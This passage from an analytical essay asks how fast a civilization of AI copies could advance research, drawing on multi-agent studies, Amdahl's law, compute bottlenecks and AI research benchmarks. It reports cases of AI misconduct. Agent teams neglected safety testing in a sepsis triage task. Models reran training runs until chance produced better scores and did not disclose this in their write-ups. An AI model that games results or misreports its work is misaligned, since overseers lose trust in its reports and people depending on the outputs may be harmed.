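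But a shared goal doesn't guarantee that any of the copies will look after the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied safety in cooperative teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but it could not do both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs built by teams than for programs built by a single agent. With two older models, the gap was five points or less. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all the models, at three points.

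In the sepsis task, agents in teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. In a statistical analysis, these differences accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Peer review and group chats did not reliably help. The most effective change was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down what safety required.

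None of this shows that the teams were less capable, since a program that treats fewer patients also saves more money. An earlier study of 12 consulting and software tasks, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found that teams were better than single agents at meeting business goals but worse at keeping to ethical rules. An AI civilization might therefore advance quickly and still be unsafe. But the habit of leaving the overall outcome to others could also slow research if copies built on one another's results without checking them.

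### Moltbook and what it lacked

The largest public gathering of AI agents so far is Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened in January 2026. Over 150,000 agents registered within three days. They founded a religion about crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) showed that people were responsible for most of the activity that drew attention. The software that runs the agents wakes them on a schedule, so an agent left alone posts at regular intervals, and repeated prompting by a person makes the timing irregular. Of 9,838 agents with enough posts to classify, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced, with the rest in between. No viral episode began with a clearly autonomous agent. The agents also had few back-and-forth conversations. Almost 94% of comments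 were direct replies to a post, with no further exchange.

*Superminds Test* (2026) posed problems to the forum and found that its joint accuracy was 0.14%, roughly a hundredth of what a single model achieved alone. The score was low mainly because nobody answered, since 98.4% of posts received no comment. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, found that agents hardly changed what they wrote in response to others, and that the forum developed no lasting leaders or shared memory. Moltbook was large and its posts stayed diverse, but its members did not learn from one another. They also had no common task, so the forum is weak evidence about copies that a company organizes for research.

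Experimenters who supply the missing parts get better results. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a population of different models that add a solution to their shared memory only if every peer that checks it approves. The models then train on these stored solutions, and their gains accumulated across four reasoning benchmarks. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents showed cumulative culture on a very small scale by inventing languages and passing some of them on to new agents, including agents that could not have constructed them alone. Both findings suggest that AI populations can accumulate knowledge when designed to, but neither comes close to a civilization.

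### Would it be separate from ours?

A population of copies working for a single company would not count as a society under the definition Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) give in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They require that members have objectives they can pursue against one another or against the system, and call a population without such objectives a "hive-mind". They think no valid AI society exists yet. The AI-civilization reply doesn't require a society in this sense. A hive-mind that divided work and accumulated knowledge would be enough, and it might waste less effort on conflict than the agents in *Worse Together* did.

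A civilization of AI copies would at least start with human culture. In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) examined three Moltbook agents whose timing rules out human control, and found agents on the forum using human traditions as engineering tools. Scholars of hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad, judge a saying by the chain of people who passed it on, and agents adapted this method to decide which software to trust. But a civilization that inherits another's culture can still diverge from it.

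Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas doubt that many copies would work together as a civilization. They expect a mixed society of humans and AI agents, in which an agent with a hard problem would copy itself, divide the work among the copies and combine the results, while people would direct some agents and take advice from others. Evans and his colleagues want builders to put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They also consider conflict useful, and would have government AIs audit the AIs of private companies, for instance.

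Evans and colleagues call Moltbook an "embryonic" glimpse of this future, but Li's findings are better evidence that it mixes humans and AI than that it is intelligent. The larger difficulty is explaining why humans would remain. Evans and colleagues write that power must check power, which is a reason to keep people involved but doesn't show that an AI civilization would need them. Their historical examples of language, law and bureaucracy don't show it either, because only people were available to take part in them. They also compare a good institution to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. By that logic, AI copies could eventually fill every role.

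## How much faster would an AI civilization advance?

If the copies do cooperate, their gain from fast thinking depends on how much of research consists of thinking. Chollet wrote that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". In his MIRI reply, Yudkowsky called this claim startling and imagined AI researchers in a virtual environment who think 1,000 times as fast as normal. They have computers but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology. A one-day training run would feel to them like almost three years, so they would have to settle for smaller experiments. Yudkowsky guessed that their AI research might go only 50 times as fast as normal.

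Computer engineers have a formula for gains of this kind, Amdahl's law. Let s be how many times faster thought becomes, and f the share of a project's time that faster thought cannot shorten. Then:

overall speed-up = 1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

If thought is 50 times as fast and f is 10%, a project takes 0.1 + 0.9/50 = 0.118 of its original time, so it goes about 8.5 times as fast. The table gives the overall speed-up for other values.

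| Share of time that thought cannot shorten (f) | Thought 50 times as fast | Thought 1,000 times as fast | Thought takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 48 | 50 |
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A thousandfold speed-up produces a gain of 50 only if f is about 2%, or roughly one week of waiting per year. That is low for a field in which a large training run can take months.

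The 2% looks even stranger beside another of Yudkowsky's guesses, that giving today's researchers processors 1,000 times as fast would speed up progress by a factor of 5 at most. If the gain really were close to 5, computers would account for about 80% of the time that research takes, and faster thought alone could make research at most about 1.25 times as fast. Both guesses can be roughly right only if fast thinkers would work differently from today's researchers, as Yudkowsky assumed when he had them run smaller experiments. They could also plan each experiment for longer and get more out of old data. A value of f taken from a human laboratory may therefore be too high for the copies, though nobody knows by how much.

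### Why more copies bring less and less

Amdahl's law, used this way, is about speed. Extra copies face a different limit because many discoveries have to wait for earlier ones. A larger population can try more ideas at each stage, but somebody is probably already trying the best ones.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the chip maker Intel as an example. Intel was spending about 17% of its sales on research and development, so it could have afforded, with difficulty, to double its researchers to try to bring out new chips twice as fast, but it did not. Yudkowsky inferred that Intel expected its largest gains from discoveries that could only come after the current ones. Carl Shulman, commenting on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting to build on other people's discoveries. On either account, hiring another thousand researchers would have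 been worth less to Intel than hiring the previous thousand.

### Chips, telescopes and factories

AI research needs chips rather than instruments such as telescopes, and the AI copies doing the research also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 economic model, treats the computing power for experiments, for running AI systems and for training new ones as separate possible bottlenecks. If total computing power is fixed, using more chips to run copies leaves fewer for their experiments.

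How much this matters depends on whether thought can replace computing power. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how computing power and researchers' labour are related, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two were substitutes in their baseline model, but complements when they accounted for the scale of state-of-the-art models. If an idea must be tested on a model of nearly full size, a company can run few tests, however clever its researchers are.

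The research group Epoch AI had already raised this objection. It argued that if the two inputs are complements, faster software progress would last only until computing power ran short, but it admitted that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly they complement each other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies to that argument. Later estimates have not settled the matter. They also come from a decade in which companies added staff and chips together, whereas an AI civilization might multiply its researchers a thousandfold with hardly any new chips. A formula that fits the first case may greatly overestimate or underestimate progress in the second.

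In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that better software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress more than ten. These estimates are judgements built on a model. Davidson and Houlden take an explosion seriously, but their estimates are well below Yudkowsky's factor of 50.

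People could be a bottleneck too, if research still needed them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and L people must do the rest, capacity cannot exceed L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)), even with unlimited computing power. The parameter σ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With 90% of tasks automated, the ceiling is close to 10 times what the people could do alone when σ is near 0, as in Amdahl's law, and 100 times when σ is 0.5. The ceiling disappears once AI can do every task, so it limits a mixed society of humans and AI but not a civilization of AI copies that can manage without people.

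The supply of chips is growing fast by industrial standards. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months. But nine months would feel like more than 37 years to copies that think 50 times as fast as people.

Other sciences have slower equipment. Yudkowsky remarked in 2013 that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still have to wait for telescope time. He also noted that most laboratories close at night so that their researchers can sleep, which suggests that people, rather than instruments, limit those laboratories. If instruments became the limit, investment in better ones would increase. Building them takes time, though. Thorstad (2024) writes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that better hardware requires mines, factories, machinery and a great deal of energy. He finds it implausible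 that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight, and a single slow one might delay the whole loop.

Yudkowsky wrote that if an AI could work out the structure of proteins by thought alone, molecular nanotechnology would probably follow very soon, and with it much faster ways of building things. DeepMind's AlphaFold has since largely solved structure prediction for single proteins, and no such technology has followed. This doesn't refute him, because there was no superintelligence to exploit the result, but it does suggest that more than one hard step separates predicting protein structures from building with molecular nanotechnology.

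### When research gets harder

Even with no waiting, the work may become harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, the pace known as Moore's law, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Genewein and colleagues argue that training more human researchers takes years and costs a great deal, whereas a company could start 18 times as many artificial ones within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. If effective computing power keeps growing tenfold a year, the company could run that many at the original cost after a little more than a year. They add that these estimates cover only the thinking, since artificial researchers still have to run experiments and collect data.

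The answer works better at lower speeds. The eighteenfold decline Bloom measured took 43 years. A civilization that advanced 8.5 times as fast as ours would go through an equal decline in about five years, and tenfold annual growth would supply the extra researchers in about fifteen months. At 50 times our pace, it would need another eighteenfold increase every ten months, which is faster than that growth could supply. The copies might speed up the growth by finding better algorithms. But people added their researchers over four decades, and adding them all at once would bring back Intel's problem.

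Thorstad thinks no number of researchers would remove the difficulty. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. He grants that AI would cope better than people with the growing amount there is to learn, but he thinks the easier discoveries run out no matter who does the research. Over many rounds of self-improvement, even a modest decline in productivity would add up to a large one.

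Thorstad argues against growth that keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he points out how easily such forecasts go wrong. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the growth of the world's population to infinity by 2026. His objections are strong against growth that keeps accelerating in this way, but weaker against a civilization that does a century of research in a decade or two and then slows down.

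### Is progress linear?

As evidence for slow progress, Chollet argued that science advances linearly even though the effort put into it keeps growing. Besides physics, he cited medicine and mathematics, which in his view was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science, but he called Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems do not grow exponentially "falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale".

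World GDP measures the value of everything people produce for sale. It grows when scientists discover something, but also when there are more workers and machines, and when old inventions reach new places. Its growth is therefore poor evidence about the pace of discovery, though it is good evidence that a complex system can grow exponentially for a long time and that people often find a way round a bottleneck, as Yudkowsky argued. Chollet's comparison is about discovery, but it rests on his own judgement of how much physics progressed in each half-century, and there is no unit of progress to check that judgement against.

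Even where progress has a unit, the shape of the curve depends on how one counts. According to Thorstad, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. The count grew by a factor of 33 million, or 25 doublings at a steady rate of one every two years. Thorstad also cites a survey in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But on the usual rating scale, each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so linear gains in rating mean exponential growth in those odds.

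The AI-civilization reply depends more on how fast progress is than on whether it is linear. If each year of human research brings roughly the same amount of progress, a civilization that fits 8.5 such years into each calendar year would also progress linearly, but it would make a century's worth of human progress in about twelve years. Chollet could still describe this progress as linear, but he could no longer call it gradual.

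It is less clear why science has needed more and more people to keep up its pace. Yudkowsky blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot" and did not expect the same of a single unified agent. That argument applies less well to a civilization of many copies, which would need some organization of its own. In 2013 he had also considered two other explanations, that problems get harder and that discoveries have to wait for one another. He conceded that if these were right, AIs spreading onto new hardware would not scale much better than human scientists do. He still thought bad institutions were the most plausible cause, but admitted that the sociology of science was not his field. Bloom's and Thorstad's figures give at least as much support to the idea that problems get harder.

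### What happens when AI does research

Several recent studies test AI systems on real research, but none tests an AI civilization, in which a large population of copies would build on one another's results for months.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. The model under test described each experiment to a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran it on a single H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and reported back. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning a model. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt at each task set the standard.

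Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it typically needed less than half the chip time to reach the same score. An attempt also cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. Efficiency bears directly on f, because a researcher who picks better experiments spends less time waiting for them. Among leading models, efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of the computing power used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to check, which probably makes the models look better than they are.

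Models did much worse when they also had to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for improving a language model after its main training. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Their results were compared with those of a recent human method that neither had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 made no real improvement.

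Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and they disclosed little or nothing about this in their write-ups. An AI civilization whose members worked like this would have to check every result before building on it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human method in training but still did not match it. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

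Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. *rTaste* (2026), another test of research judgement, cites the study for showing that the agents were poor at judging when they had enough evidence. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts open-ended research with the narrow tasks in most benchmarks, where success is easy to verify. Two questions are a small sample, and all these findings may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities AI research requires are also getting harder to measure.

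Mathematics has gone very differently. In 2013, Yudkowsky named it as a field limited only by how fast its researchers think, so its f should be close to zero. In November 2026, Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* reported a new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, which settled a problem that had been open for decades. The three computer scientists who published it wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The same month, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and gave AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his mind.

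Patel may be right, but mathematics differs from AI research in two ways. Mathematicians seldom wait for experiments, and they can check a proof when they have one. Better-chosen experiments and more chips will help if waiting is what slows AI research, but if the main difficulty is judging whether results are good, copies that think 50 times as fast may just produce doubtful results faster.
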